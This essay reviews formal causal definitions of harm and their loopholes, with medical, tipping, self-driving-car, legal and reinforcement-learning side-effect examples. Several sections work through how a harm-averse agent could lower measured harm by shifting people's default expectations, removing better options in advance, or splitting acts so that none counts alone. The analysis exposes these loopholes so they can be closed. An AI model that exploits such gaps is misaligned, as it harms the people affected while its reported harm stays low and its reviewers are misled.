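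The Halpern-Pearl test still finds that the officer caused the death. If we hold fixed that the first sniper did not shoot, which is what happened, and change the officer's decision, the second sniper does not shoot either and the soldier survives. The default utility must be above that of death, or the sniper who fired would not have harmed the soldier. The officer therefore also counts as having harmed him. H3 does not change this verdict, because a rescue attempt would have left the soldier no worse off than he was. If the default action is to attempt the rescue, the harm is zero, since the soldier would have died anyway.

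Beckers and colleagues respond to this example in the 2024 journal version of *A Causal Analysis of Harm*. They accept that the test can give implausible results in such cases, and discuss a simpler case in which an officer decides whether to order two soldiers to fire and one of them is a spy who will do the opposite. They set the problem aside as an unsolved one for theories of causation in general. They are right that it is not limited to harm, but it affects their definition of harm and not the but-for definition.

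Beckers and colleagues also accept a similar result in a case modeled on *Sophie's Choice*, where someone must choose which of two children will live. If we hold the first child's survival fixed and switch the choice to the second child, both survive. They conclude that the choice strictly harms the person making it, although no available choice would have saved both children. Many people would agree that something terrible has happened to her. It is less clear that her own choice did the harm, since the other choice would have been just as bad for her.

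The but-for test alone cannot deal with Batman's heart attack or similar cases. Richens and colleagues address them by letting the modeller include only certain causal paths in the comparison, as in their treatment of the theft. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller "a significant extra degree of freedom to tailor the results", and they want a principled way to choose the paths.

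Richens and colleagues regard this freedom as necessary, and support their view with two stories that have the same causal model. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob before a better thief can steal $2. In the other, Alice shoots Bob, killing him painlessly, before a captor can torture him to death. Most people would say that Alice harms Bob in the first story but not in the second. Richens and colleagues get these answers by ignoring Alice's effect on the better thief in the first story and including her effect on the captor in the second. A default utility gives the same answers if the modeller assumes that Bob could expect to keep his $2 in the first story, but could expect nothing better than a quick death in the second. Under both approaches, the modeller therefore has to make a further choice to distinguish the stories.

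The two groups also disagree about whether the stronger test is practical. Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether an action caused harm is DP-complete, so the calculation time probably grows exponentially with the number of variables. They expect most useful models to be small, and note that the much faster but-for test is often sufficient. Richens and colleagues point out that even their simple model of aripiprazole has a continuous range of doses and outcomes, so nobody could check every possibility one by one.

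### The debate in precision medicine

Statisticians have had a similar argument about precision medicine, which tries to fit treatments to individual patients. Judea Pearl and his collaborators have proposed that treatment decisions take into account what would have happened to the patient under the treatment they did not receive. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn (2023) defend traditional decision theory against these proposals. They call the approach "dangerously misguided" and expect it to do harm in practice.

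Beckers and colleagues express the disagreement as two decision rules. P(B) is the probability that a patient would recover with the treatment but die without it, and P(H) is the probability that the patient would die with it but recover without it. Dawid and Senn would treat whenever the treatment raises the recovery rate, which is equivalent to P(B) > P(H). Mueller and Pearl interpret "first, do no harm" as a reason to give P(H) more weight. They do not state a rule, but Beckers and colleagues take them to favour treating only if P(B) > (1 + λ)P(H), for some λ ≥ 0.

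If the only alternative were no treatment, Dawid and Senn would give treatment 2 because it raises the recovery rate. Under the rule attributed to Mueller and Pearl, a doctor would give it only if λ were below 3, the same limit as for the harm-averse agent of Richens and colleagues. Mueller and Pearl's attributed rule is a special case of the rule that agent follows, with no treatment as the default action.

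In *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*, Sarvet and Stensrud agree with Dawid and Senn and extend the discussion beyond a single treatment with two outcomes. Mueller and Pearl objected to the idea that a rational decision-maker might ignore counterfactuals altogether. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) answer that counterfactual analyses and analyses based only on experiments always agree about whether there is harm, and they conclude that the two camps will make equivalent decisions "in uncontroversial settings". That qualification matters because a doctor with λ above 3 would refuse to give treatment 2 even though it saves more patients than it kills. Sawant and Stensrud add that when a disease has more outcomes than recovery and death, data often cannot show whether a treatment does more good than harm in the counterfactual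 sense unless researchers make strong, untestable assumptions.

Beckers and colleagues regard this debate as a simplified version of their own dispute with Richens and colleagues. They think Mueller and Pearl inherit the problems of the but-for test and of using no treatment as the default, while Dawid, Senn, Sarvet and Stensrud inherit the limitations of maximising expected utility. The simplification also hides the choice of default, because a single treatment can only be compared with no treatment. With a second treatment, someone has to decide which comparison matters.

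### Who decides what a person could expect

Beckers and colleagues say that many factors can go into a good default. They "do not give a general recipe" for choosing one and "view this flexibility as a feature".

This flexibility helps show what people disagree about. When two people dispute whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending his life, Beckers and colleagues can describe them as agreeing on the facts and utilities but not on the default. The definition does not settle the dispute, and they do not intend it to. They say users will need guidance on which defaults are reasonable, and that they know of no earlier work on the question.

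The choice of default is harder to leave open when one party stands to gain from it. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a hospital uses software to look for brain tumours in scans. The software is more accurate than human doctors overall, but it misses one patient's operable tumour, and he dies. His family and the hospital agree that a human doctor would probably have saved him. The family compares his death with the care a human would have given. The hospital replies that using the software is the best policy, and that only outcomes possible under that policy are relevant. Beckers and colleagues model this as a disagreement about the right default. The hospital benefits from a low default, and its past care helps to determine what its patients can expect.

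## Lowering what people expect

If harming people means leaving them worse off than they could expect, an agent can stop causing harm by getting them to expect less. The golf shop clerk did this when she made a month's wait normal. Her method works only if the default depends on people's expectations and those expectations depend on her conduct. Several worked examples in the formal literature have a default of this kind. The evidence on how easily expectations change is mixed.

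### Defaults that come from custom

In one example, Batman considers tipping his waiter but keeps the money. Beckers and colleagues think this harms the waiter in the United States, where tips make up much of a waiter's income and almost every customer leaves one, so they set the default utility to that of a tipped waiter. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, they set the default to the utility of an untipped waiter, so Batman does no harm.

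In a later version, Beckers and colleagues add numbers. The bill is $100, each dollar of the tip is worth 0.01 to the waiter, and the customary tip of 20% gives a default of 0.2. If a diner has $30 in her wallet and leaves $12, the harm is 0.20 − 0.12 = 0.08. If the custom fell to 12%, the same $12 tip would harm nobody. A company whose card terminals suggest the tip in most of a country's restaurants might be able to lower the custom, though a single diner can't.

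When Robin is Batman's longtime caddy, his default depends on a much smaller custom, Batman's habit of buying him golf clubs every season. Batman's past gifts have raised the default. If he had never given Robin anything, he could keep this year's clubs without harming him. So an agent that wants to avoid causing harm has a reason not to start giving gifts if it expects to stop one day.

Presumably the custom can also fade. The first season without new clubs would harm Robin, but after five such seasons he might no longer have reason to expect them. Beckers and colleagues do not say how long this would take.

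### The patient who is used to his medicine

The third example shows how a lower default affects a decision. A doctor can give a patient medication, which keeps the patient stable but doesn't cure him, or operate, which either cures or kills him. Beckers and colleagues assign a utility of 1 to a cure, 0.5 to being stable and 0 to death. Let p be the probability that the patient dies in surgery. Surgery then has an expected utility of 1 − p, which is higher than medication's 0.5 whenever p is below 0.5.

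The formula for quantitative harm compares the patient's utility with the default or with the best alternative, whichever is lower. Assume that the doctor can choose only medication or surgery, and that each patient either would or would not survive surgery. With a default of 1, medication harms a patient by 0.5 if he would have survived surgery, which has a probability of 1 − p, so its expected harm is 0.5(1 − p). Surgery harms a patient by 0.5 if he dies, because he would have had 0.5 on medication, so its expected harm is 0.5p.

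Now suppose the patient has taken the medication for some time and is used to it. Beckers and colleagues consider 0.5 a reasonable default for him. Medication leaves him at that level, so it causes no harm, while the expected harm of surgery is still 0.5p.

| Default utility | Harm of medication | Harm of surgery | Harms if p = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5(1 − p) | 0.5p | 0.49 and 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5p | 0 and 0.01 |

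For the higher default, Beckers and colleagues give 0.5 and p instead of the figures in the first row. They compare every outcome with full health, even when the patient's other option would not have given him that. This does not affect their conclusion, because both pairs of figures favour surgery exactly when p is below one half.

With the lower default, medication is less harmful than surgery whenever surgery carries any risk. If the risk is 2%, an agent that minimises expected harm operates on a new patient but leaves the long-term patient on his medicine, although they have the same disease and the same odds. The lower default has less effect on an agent that maximises utility minus λ times the harm. For the long-term patient, surgery scores 0.98 − 0.01λ and medication scores 0.5, so this agent chooses medication only if λ is above 48. It operates on the new patient at any λ.

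Beckers and colleagues defend the lower default by arguing that nobody should risk a bad outcome when another option is certain to be good enough. Many patients would agree, but the default fell because a doctor had prescribed the medicine. A clinic that earns more from repeat prescriptions than from operations could start every patient on medication and continue the treatment for decades. Under the definition, this would count as a harm of 0.49 at the start and no further harm after that.

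A patient may get used to the medicine by finding ways to live well with his condition, or only by giving up hope of a cure, and lowering the default treats both cases alike. In the first case, staying on the medicine harms him less because his utility on it has risen, but in the second his life is as restricted as it was before.

### How a default can drift

A default based on a person's own past well-being can fall a long way through a series of small steps. The two invented examples below involve a care home whose residents' well-being is measured from 0 to 1. In both, the home could restore the old level of care at any time, so a better alternative is always available and only the default limits the measured harm.

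In the first example, the default is the resident's well-being in the previous quarter, and a regulator permits any change that causes a harm of at most 0.05. The home cuts its care every quarter, and each cut lowers her well-being by 0.05, which the rule allows. After twenty cuts, her well-being has fallen from 1 to 0, and the harms add up to 1. If the default were her original well-being, the harms over those five years would add up to 10.5 (0.05 in the first quarter, 0.10 in the second, and so on up to 1). That total would grow by 1 every quarter afterward, while the total under the moving default would stay at 1 for the rest of her life.

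In the second example, the home makes one large cut, from 1 to 0.5, and never reverses it. The default moves halfway to the resident's current level each quarter. The measured harm is therefore 0.5 in the first quarter, 0.25 in the second and 0.125 in the third, and it adds up to about 1 however long the loss lasts. In general, if the default closes a fraction *a* of the gap each period, a permanent loss of L adds up to a total measured harm of L/*a*. A slower default, with *a* = 0.1, would raise the total for the same cut to 5, which is still finite even though the loss is permanent.

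An agent that plans far enough ahead can treat this sum as a one-off penalty. Suppose the cut saves money that raises other people's well-being by 0.6 a quarter, and the agent maximises everyone's total utility minus the harm, with λ = 1. If the default stays at 1, the cut scores 0.6 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.4 each quarter, so the agent never makes it. With the moving default, the net gain in utility is still 0.1 a quarter, but the harm penalty shrinks towards zero, and after ten quarters the total gain makes up for the total penalty.

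### Whether people's standards move

These calculations assume a default that adjusts in a set way. Experiments can test whether people's own standards adjust like this. Beckers and colleagues cite one such experiment, *The influence of contextual reward statistics on risk preference* (Rigoli, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016), as evidence that people use a default that depends on context.

In that experiment, 21 people lay in a brain scanner and chose repeatedly between a sure sum of money and a gamble with equal chances of double that sum or nothing. They completed four blocks of 140 choices. The sure sums ranged from £1 to £5 in two blocks and from £2 to £6 in the other two, and a panel showed the range before each block. The experiment tested whether £3 would seem worth less among larger sums, as an ordinary dish disappoints in a good restaurant, or worth more by association with them.

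On average, the context made no difference to how often people gambled, even on sums that occurred in both ranges. An effect appeared only when the researchers accounted for individual tastes. Participants who gambled more as the sums grew also gambled more on a given sum in the low-value blocks, where it was relatively large. Those who preferred to gamble on small sums did the opposite. The correlation across participants was 0.56 (p = 0.008). People therefore seem to have valued the same £3 more highly when the other sums were smaller. This shift was already present in the first twenty choices of a block. *Risk preference and choice stochasticity during decisions for other people* lists six studies with this pattern, including the 2016 one, all with Rigoli as first author.

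This fits a default that falls when the surroundings get worse, but Rigoli and colleagues think the context changes the utility function itself. Beckers and colleagues reply that a change in the default explains the data just as well, and they call for experiments that could distinguish the two explanations. The same question arises about the patient, who may have come to value his life on medication more or may only be comparing it with something worse. The participants were also choosing money for themselves, not judging whether anyone had harmed them.

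Experiments on categories come closer to that kind of judgement. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each one was blue. For some participants, blue dots became rarer after the first 200. These participants began to call dots blue that they had not called blue before. The effect persisted when the researchers warned participants about the change or paid them to be consistent. In another of the seven studies, participants played members of an ethics board and judged 240 research proposals. When unethical proposals became rarer, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

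In these studies, people became stricter as bad cases became rare. An agent that wants to lower the standard needs people to become more lenient as bad cases become common. Levari and colleagues tested this once, with dots. When blue dots became more common, participants called fewer of the borderline dots blue. The researchers did not run the same test with unethical proposals, which would have been much closer to the case of the clerk and her customers.

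Later research only partly supports the original effect. Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024), in *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, had 138 students sort 240 short descriptions of behaviour into signs of mental illness and other behaviour. For about half of the students, descriptions of clear illness fell from a third of the total to about 4%, and these students became more likely to see illness in the other descriptions. The effect was small (p = 0.02), and the researchers estimated that a study of this size had only a 65% chance of detecting it. They too call for a test with rising prevalence. A researcher has nominated the 2018 paper for replication on a website run by FORRT and is looking for collaborators.

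Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note an older finding that points the other way. In visual search, people usually miss more targets when targets are rare, because they become less willing to call an ambiguous item a target. According to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of how experts and novices recognise cancerous blood cells, the direction of the effect can depend on whether people learn after each judgement if they were right. People who judge whether a company has treated them badly seldom get such feedback.

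Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, doubt that the effect is universal. They cite experiments in which it appeared when people judged women's body size but not men's, which suggests that social norms affect it. They also trained a small neural network on two categories, one of which became rare halfway through. When they tested the network on data with few examples of that category, it recognised only 61% of them. It leaned towards the common category, whereas people tend to lean towards the rare one. If a program learned from past cases what counts as harm, its standard might drift in a different direction from that of the people it serves.

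The experiments closest to the care home's twenty small cuts are in *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009). In its four laboratory studies, participants had to catch cheating. They were less likely to criticise other people's behaviour when it worsened gradually than when it worsened abruptly. People may also misbehave more themselves when the change is gradual. *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an experiment in which participants cheated at twice the rate of other groups when the opportunities to cheat started small and grew step by step.

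The watchdog studies need independent confirmation before anyone relies on them. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation found research misconduct, which she denies, in other papers. Many Co-Authors, where her collaborators report who handled the data in their joint work, has a page on the watchdog paper.

### Reasonable expectations of privacy

American courts have a similar problem with privacy. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and since *Katz v. United States* (1967) its protection has depended largely on whether a person had a "reasonable expectation of privacy". If that expectation were only a prediction, the government could reduce people's protection by searching them more often and telling them so.

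The Supreme Court discussed this possibility in footnote 5 of *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). It imagined the government announcing on national television that it would now enter homes without a warrant, after which people might no longer expect privacy at home. The Court wrote that expectations "conditioned" in this way could not determine what the Fourth Amendment protects, and that judges would have to ask a normative question instead.

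The decision in Smith v. Maryland still relied partly on what people expect. At police request, a telephone company had recorded the numbers that Smith dialled from his home. The majority held that he had no legitimate expectation of privacy in those numbers, partly because telephone users know that the company can record them. Justice Marshall objected in dissent that, on this reasoning, officials could weaken the protection of letters and calls simply by announcing that they would monitor random samples. He thought the Court should ask what risks people ought to have to accept in a free society.

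In *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity*, Kugler and Strahilevitz (2017) used a real change in the law to study whether such announcements would change expectations. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously, and to many people's surprise, that police generally need a warrant to search the mobile phone of someone they have arrested. Kugler and Strahilevitz surveyed Americans shortly before the ruling, shortly after it, and again one and two years later, and weighted their samples to match the census.

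Just after the ruling, people expected slightly more privacy for the contents of their phones. The increase appeared only among the roughly 40% of respondents who had heard of the ruling, and it had disappeared a year later. Kugler and Strahilevitz conclude that expectations of privacy are much more stable than judges and scholars had assumed.

Their surveys are good evidence that a single announcement, even a prominent one, has little long-term effect on what people expect. They are weaker evidence about the clerk, whose customers learned what to expect by waiting for their own golf clubs. Few people have the police search their phone, so hardly anyone had personal experience to reinforce the news. *Riley* also increased people's protection, and expectations might behave differently when the law takes protection away.

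### What people are owed

Footnote 5 suggests a reply to the whole problem, which is to set the default at what people are owed, regardless of what they have come to predict. Bob has paid for his golf clubs, so the shop owes him prompt delivery even if every other customer waits a month. The care home owes its residents the care in their contracts. If doctors owe a new patient the offer of an operation, they also owe it to a patient with the same disease who has got used to his medicine, so his default stays at 1. Beckers and colleagues seem to have something like this in mind when they say that nothing in the original golf clubs story suggests that Robin is "entitled to expect" a set.

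The reply works in these cases because what people are owed comes from a payment, a contract or a medical duty, and the agent's later conduct does not change it. In other cases, what people are owed depends on what others usually do. A waiter has a claim to a 20% tip only because American diners usually leave about that much. Robin has a claim to new clubs only because Batman has always bought them. If the custom changes, so does the claim, which means the default can still shift even when it is defined as what people are owed.

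Legal norms can also depend on practice. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), police pointed a thermal imager at a house to detect heat from lamps used to grow marijuana. The Supreme Court held that this was a search, partly because the device was "not in general public use". Justice Stevens pointed out in his dissent that this test protects people less as such devices become more common, even though the threat to privacy will probably grow.

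Someone also has to decide what is owed in each case, and that person's standards can shift too. Levari and colleagues asked participants on a mock ethics board whether researchers should be allowed to carry out a study. The question was about a norm rather than a prediction, but the answers still changed with the mix of proposals the participants had seen. A written rule gives that person something to check decisions against, although telling the participants who judged dots to be consistent was not enough to make them consistent.

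How easily an agent can shift a norm therefore depends on whose practice the norm follows. If it follows the practice of a whole trade, a single golf shop has little influence over it, and the consumer body could have stopped the clerk by comparing her shop with others. This protection is much weaker against an agent that accounts for most of the trade. If most hospitals used the same software to look for tumours, its error rate would soon become the norm.

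Under a one-way rule, practice could create a claim but not remove it. The clerk would gain nothing by making customers wait, and Batman could not end Robin's claim by withholding clubs for a few seasons. But Batman would owe Robin a new set every season for as long as Robin caddied for him, so a harm-averse agent in his position would have an even stronger reason never to buy the first one.

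## Removing better options before the decision

Beckers and colleagues measure harm by comparing a person's utility with the default or the best alternative, whichever is lower. The clinic and the care home lowered the default. An agent that cannot lower the default may be able to lower the best alternative instead, by making sure no better option exists when it has to decide.

Without this comparison, a surgeon who could offer only temporary relief would count as harming her patients. But the comparison makes harm depend on which alternatives the model contains, and the agent may have influenced that list.

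The tipping example shows how much the list can matter. Each dollar is worth 0.01 to the waiter, and the customary $20 gives a default of 0.2. This time the diner, Alice, has only $5 in her wallet, the restaurant accepts only cash tips, and there is no cash machine nearby. If she leaves the $5, she does no harm, because she could not have given more. If she leaves $1, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If she had $30 in her wallet, the harm from the same $1 tip would be 0.19, although the waiter would receive the same amount.

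### The empty wallet

Beckers and colleagues do not say why Alice has so little cash. Suppose she had $20 that she would have tipped in full, but she left it at home. Leaving it there cost the waiter $20 and so harmed him by 0.20. Her lack of cash excuses her at the table, but the definition still counts the earlier harm.

Now suppose that Alice also decides, before she goes out, not to leave a tip. Let L be 1 if she leaves her cash at home and N be 1 if she decides not to tip. The waiter gets $20 only if both are 0, and in fact both are 1. The test of causation gives these results:

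- Leaving the cash at home does not cause the waiter's loss. If we change L to 0, Alice has the money but still does not tip. Holding N at its actual value makes no difference, because that value is 1.
- Deciding not to tip does not cause the loss either. If we change N to 0, Alice wants to tip but has no money.
- The two acts together do cause it. If we change both variables to 0, the waiter gets $20. The pair also meets the minimality condition, which rules out a combination if a smaller part of it would pass the test alone.

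Neither act harms the waiter, but the pair harms him by 0.20. The table shows all four cases.

| | Alice is willing to tip | Alice decides not to tip |
|---|---|---|
| She brings her cash | No harm | Her decision causes a harm of 0.20 |
| She leaves it at home | Leaving it causes a harm of 0.20 | Neither act causes harm, but the pair causes a harm of 0.20 |

An agent that has decided not to tip can use this gap. If it brings its cash, not tipping causes a harm of 0.2. If it leaves the cash at home, leaving the cash and not tipping each have a harm of zero when judged separately. In both cases, the waiter gets nothing and his default stays at 0.2.

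In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers and colleagues call each act in such a pair "part of a cause", but their definition of harm requires a whole cause. If it accepted parts, each of Alice's acts would count as a harm of 0.20, and software that added up the harm of separate acts would calculate a total of 0.40 for a loss of 0.20.

The result also depends on which variables the model includes. A modeller could add a variable for Alice refusing to tip while she has cash in her wallet. She never did this, because she had no cash with her. If we hold fixed that she never refused in this way and put the money back in her wallet, the waiter gets his $20. Leaving the cash at home would then count as the cause of his loss, just as Batman's heart attack caused his death although a cannonball was about to kill him. Both models fit the story, but only the model without this variable implies that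 no single act of Alice's caused harm.

A default action solves the problem only if it covers both bringing the cash and tipping. If the default is only to bring the cash, Alice would still have refused to tip, and if it is only to tip, she would have had nothing to tip with. The harm is zero in both comparisons, but 0.20 when the default covers both acts.

### The options a manufacturer builds in

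A company can also limit a machine's options when designing it. Beckers and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead on a highway and would hit it within 8 seconds if it stayed on course. Under the manufacturer's standard, the driver, Bob, does not have to watch the road, and he has 10 seconds to take control after an alert. Because 10 seconds is too long in such cases, the manufacturer has given the car only two options for them: do nothing or steer into the safety fence. The car steers into the fence and injures Bob.

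Bob's car hit the fence, which gave him a utility of 0.5. His utility would have been 0 if it had hit the stationary car and 1 if he had escaped injury. The default utility is also 1. If we hold fixed the fact that his car did not hit the stationary car, and suppose that it did nothing, Bob is unhurt. Steering into the fence therefore caused his injury and harmed him. It did not *strictly* harm him, because doing nothing would actually have led to the worse collision. The manufacturer can therefore argue that the car was right to cause the harm.

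Bob objects that the car should have alerted him. He says he could have swerved into the oncoming lane and back after passing the obstacle. If the model includes "alert Bob" as a third option, and Bob is right about his driving, the alert would have left him unhurt, so steering into the fence strictly harmed him. Beckers and colleagues use the two models to show exactly where Bob and the manufacturer disagree, but do not try to settle the dispute.

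The missing option affects whether the car's action counts as strict harm, but not the amount of harm. The quantitative formula leaves out the condition for strict harm, so it gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 with either list of options. The Halpern-Pearl test finds a better outcome for Bob even though neither of the car's two options would have produced it. The list matters more with a but-for comparison. The harm is zero if the default action is doing nothing, because the fence was better for Bob than the collision, and 0.5 if the default is alerting him.

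The stronger test therefore gives some protection against a manufacturer that removes options, but it does not distinguish this manufacturer from an innocent one. A car that had no way of saving Bob from injury would also receive a figure of 0.5. The condition for strict harm was meant to identify cases where the agent could have done better, and it can do so only if the list of options is fair.

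Beckers and colleagues do not expect every case to have a single correct model, and they say that users will need guidelines for choosing a model's variables and values. The agent's own list of options is a poor guide when the agent or its maker has removed some of them. But a model cannot include every car that the manufacturer might have built, because Bob could then complain that his had no ejector seat.

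Treating the manufacturer's design decision as an action in the model can narrow the dispute. Suppose the manufacturer had allowed the car to alert drivers in such cases. If the car would then have alerted Bob and he would have swerved in time, the design decision strictly harmed him. Whether Bob could have reacted within 8 seconds is a factual question that engineers can investigate.

This approach has the same gap as the tipping example. If the car's software would have chosen the fence even with an alert available, removing the alert made no difference to Bob, so the design decision did not cause his injury.

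### A rescue that breaks an arm

Beckers and colleagues analyse a case from the philosopher Shiffrin in which Betty is drowning in a fast-moving river. Veronica grabs Betty's arm and pulls her out, accidentally breaking the arm. Shiffrin thinks Veronica harmed Betty, because Veronica could have pulled her out without breaking it.

If the model's only options are this rescue and no rescue, Veronica did no harm, because Betty would otherwise have drowned. If the model also includes a rescue that leaves the arm unbroken, whether Veronica did harm depends on the default. Suppose Betty's utility is 0 if she drowns, 0.8 if she survives with a broken arm and 1 if she is unhurt. The harm is then 0.2 if the default is 1, and there is no harm if the default is 0. Beckers and colleagues find a default of 0 defensible too, because someone who is drowning presumably cares only about getting out alive.

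Now suppose that Veronica pushed Betty into the river, and that the only way to save her was to pull her by the arm. The rescue itself is still harmless, because Veronica had no better option by then. But Veronica caused that by pushing Betty in. Without the push, Betty would have been on the bank with an unbroken arm. If Betty's default is that of a person standing safely on the bank, the push harmed her by 0.2.

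Veronica's push therefore counts as a harm under the definition, even when judged separately from the rescue, because it made Betty worse off whatever Veronica chose to do later. Leaving the cash at home made no difference to the waiter once Alice had decided not to tip, so nothing she did earlier counts as a harm.

Veronica still has a reason to rescue Betty, because if she had pushed Betty in and let her drown, the push would have caused a harm of 1.

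### Inabilities of one's own making

Moral philosophers have long argued about a similar problem. Many accept that "ought" implies "can", which means that a person has no duty to do what she cannot do. But people could then escape their duties by making themselves unable to carry them out.

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who rejects the principle, gave an example of this in 1984. Adams promises at noon to meet Brown at six. At five he goes to a cinema 65 minutes away from the meeting place. At six he cannot be there, so the principle implies that he no longer ought to be. But if Adams phoned from the cinema at six, Brown could naturally say that Adams ought to be there now, even if Brown knew that Adams could not be.

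Sinnott-Armstrong and three colleagues later tested a similar case in *Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions* (Chituc, Henne and colleagues, 2016). Adams has promised to meet Brown for lunch at noon, and the drive takes 30 minutes. In one version, he leaves on time but his car breaks down. In the other, he decides he does not want to have lunch with Brown and stays home until 11:45. Participants read both versions and said whether it was still true at 11:45 that Adams ought to meet Brown at noon.

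*An Empirical Refutation of 'Ought' Implies 'Can'* (Henne, Chituc and colleagues, 2016), by the same four researchers, gives the figures. When the car had broken down, 68% of participants denied that Adams still ought to meet Brown. When Adams had chosen to stay at home and could no longer get there in time, 60% said he still ought to. In a follow-up experiment, participants' judgements about what someone ought to do were related to their judgements about blame but not about ability. In a third, participants said a person ought to do the impossible only when he had a moral obligation and was to blame for being unable to meet it.

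Henne and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that participants might have misunderstood the story and thought that Adams could still arrive on time, but the results of the second experiment did not change when the researchers excluded people who made this mistake. Another is that philosophers might use "ought" in a special sense, but they would then have to explain that sense and why it should matter to anyone else. Most people do withdraw an "ought" when a car accident prevents someone from keeping a promise, but Henne and colleagues think this is because the accident excuses the person, not simply because she is unable to come.

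The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The majority was only 60%, the participants were judging a promise and not a harm, and other experimenters have concluded that ordinary people do accept the principle that "ought" implies "can". Henne and colleagues also allow that the principle may hold when someone is deciding what to do now. This matters for software because a harm-averse agent uses its measure of harm to make decisions. The agent has no use for options that no longer exist when it chooses its next action, but a regulator who reviews its conduct afterwards may want to consider them.

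A definition of harm could follow the majority in these experiments by still counting any option the agent was to blame for losing. If a thief had taken Alice's money and left her with $5, tipping $5 would still do no harm. If she had left the rest at home to avoid tipping, tipping $5 would cause a harm of 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15. Under this rule, Alice would also do harm if she had brought no cash and had already decided not to tip.

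But someone would then have to decide who was to blame before calculating the harm. Beckers and colleagues keep blame and harm separate, partly because natural events can cause harm without anyone being to blame. They also say that people are usually blameworthy for an outcome only if it is a harm, so the rule could become circular. Leaving the cash at home caused no harm in itself, so any blame for it would have to come from Alice's intentions, which are not part of the definition.

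### Defendants who create their own defence

Criminal courts face the same problem when defendants create the circumstances that would normally justify or excuse a crime. Someone who burns a field to stop a forest fire from reaching a town can usually claim that he chose the lesser evil. In *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense*, Robinson (1985) considers a "grand schemer" who starts the forest fire himself so that he will be justified in burning his enemy's farm.

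The law might refuse him the defence. Robinson accepts that this might deter him, but argues that it has bad effects if he goes ahead anyway. Once the forest is burning, everyone should want the schemer to save the town, but he has less reason to save it without the defence. The farm's owner could also lawfully stop him. And if a neighbour helped him burn the field, the neighbour would be justified but the schemer would be committing a crime by doing the same thing.

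Robinson also finds the existing rules inconsistent. The Model Penal Code, a template for American state laws, treats the problem differently for each of the five defences he examines. Read literally, its rule on lesser evils can deny the defence to someone who started the fire through negligence but not to someone who started it on purpose. Robinson thinks the drafters may have overlooked this.

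He proposes to keep the defence for the later act and punish the earlier one. The schemer would be justified in burning the farm, but he would be guilty of intentionally causing its destruction by starting the forest fire. He would be guilty even if someone else burned the farm to save the town. He would still have a reason to save the town, because he could otherwise be liable for its destruction.

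Robinson applies the same reasoning to a speeding driver who must either hit two pedestrians or crash into a grocery store. The driver is justified in choosing the store, but he can be guilty of recklessly damaging it because he was speeding. Similarly, Bob could blame the manufacturer for removing the alert, even if steering into the fence was the car's best remaining option.

Christopher (2017), in *Exculpation as Inculpation*, reports that the criminal law mostly refuses such defences, while most theorists would allow the defence but punish the defendant for creating it. Alexander (2012), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense*, sees no theoretical problem, because a person can be culpable for an earlier act but not for a later one, so each can be judged separately.

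That approach works for the schemer and for Veronica, whose earlier acts caused the damage. It is less reliable when neither the earlier act nor the later one is enough for a conviction. *Contrived Defenses and Deterrent Threats* (Finkelstein and Katz, 2008) describes a burglar who has himself shot from a cannon through the window of a jewellery store. Burglary requires a person to enter a building. He arranged the shot voluntarily, but he was not entering a building then, and by the time he entered he was flying through the air and could not control his movements. Neither moment seems to satisfy the definition of the crime, although he planned the whole thing.

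Finkelstein and Katz ask whether a plan must be acceptable if every part of it is. They note that physical objects often have properties that their parts lack. The molecules of a blue object, for example, are not blue. On Michael Moore's view, which they discuss, a court needs to find only one voluntary act, at any time, that caused the prohibited result and that the defendant committed with the required state of mind. For crimes such as burglary, Moore would count causing one's own entry as entering, so a court could convict the man in the cannon.

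Moore's search would not find such an act in Alice's case, because in the simple model neither leaving her cash at home nor deciding not to tip caused the waiter's loss. Someone would have to judge the two acts together, which requires knowing which acts to combine. That is easy with two acts, but if software had made 20 decisions, there would be more than a million possible combinations to check, unless someone judged its whole policy at once.

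## Choosing the moment from which the comparison starts

In Immerman's example, a man poisons a drink and then knocks it out of his victim's hand. Whether he saved a life, compared with doing nothing, depends on when the comparison starts. If it starts just before he knocked the drink away, he saved a life. If it starts before he added the poison, he saved nobody and spilled a drink that would have been safe.

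When an agent acts many times in a row, this problem comes up at every step. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to maximize reward, know it from their work on side effects. These are changes an agent makes to its surroundings while pursuing its goal because its reward doesn't discourage them. For example, a robot rewarded for crossing a room quickly may break a vase in its path. This research measures changes to the world rather than harm to a person, but it has examined the starting moment more closely than the work on harm has.

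### Three reference points

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at each step. The agent receives

r(s_t, a_t) − β × d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

Here r is the reward for taking action a_t in state s_t, and s_{t+1} is the state that follows. The function d measures how far s_{t+1} is from a baseline state, s′_{t+1}, and β sets the weight of this penalty, as λ does for harm. With a suitable β, the robot walks around the vase, because the detour reduces its reward only slightly. A cooking robot still breaks eggs for an omelette, because it cannot get its reward without breaking them.

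The paper compares three baselines:

- The *starting state*, s′_t = s_0, is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The *inaction baseline*, s′_t = s_t^(0), is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start.
- The *stepwise inaction baseline*, s′_t = s_t^(t−1), is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action.

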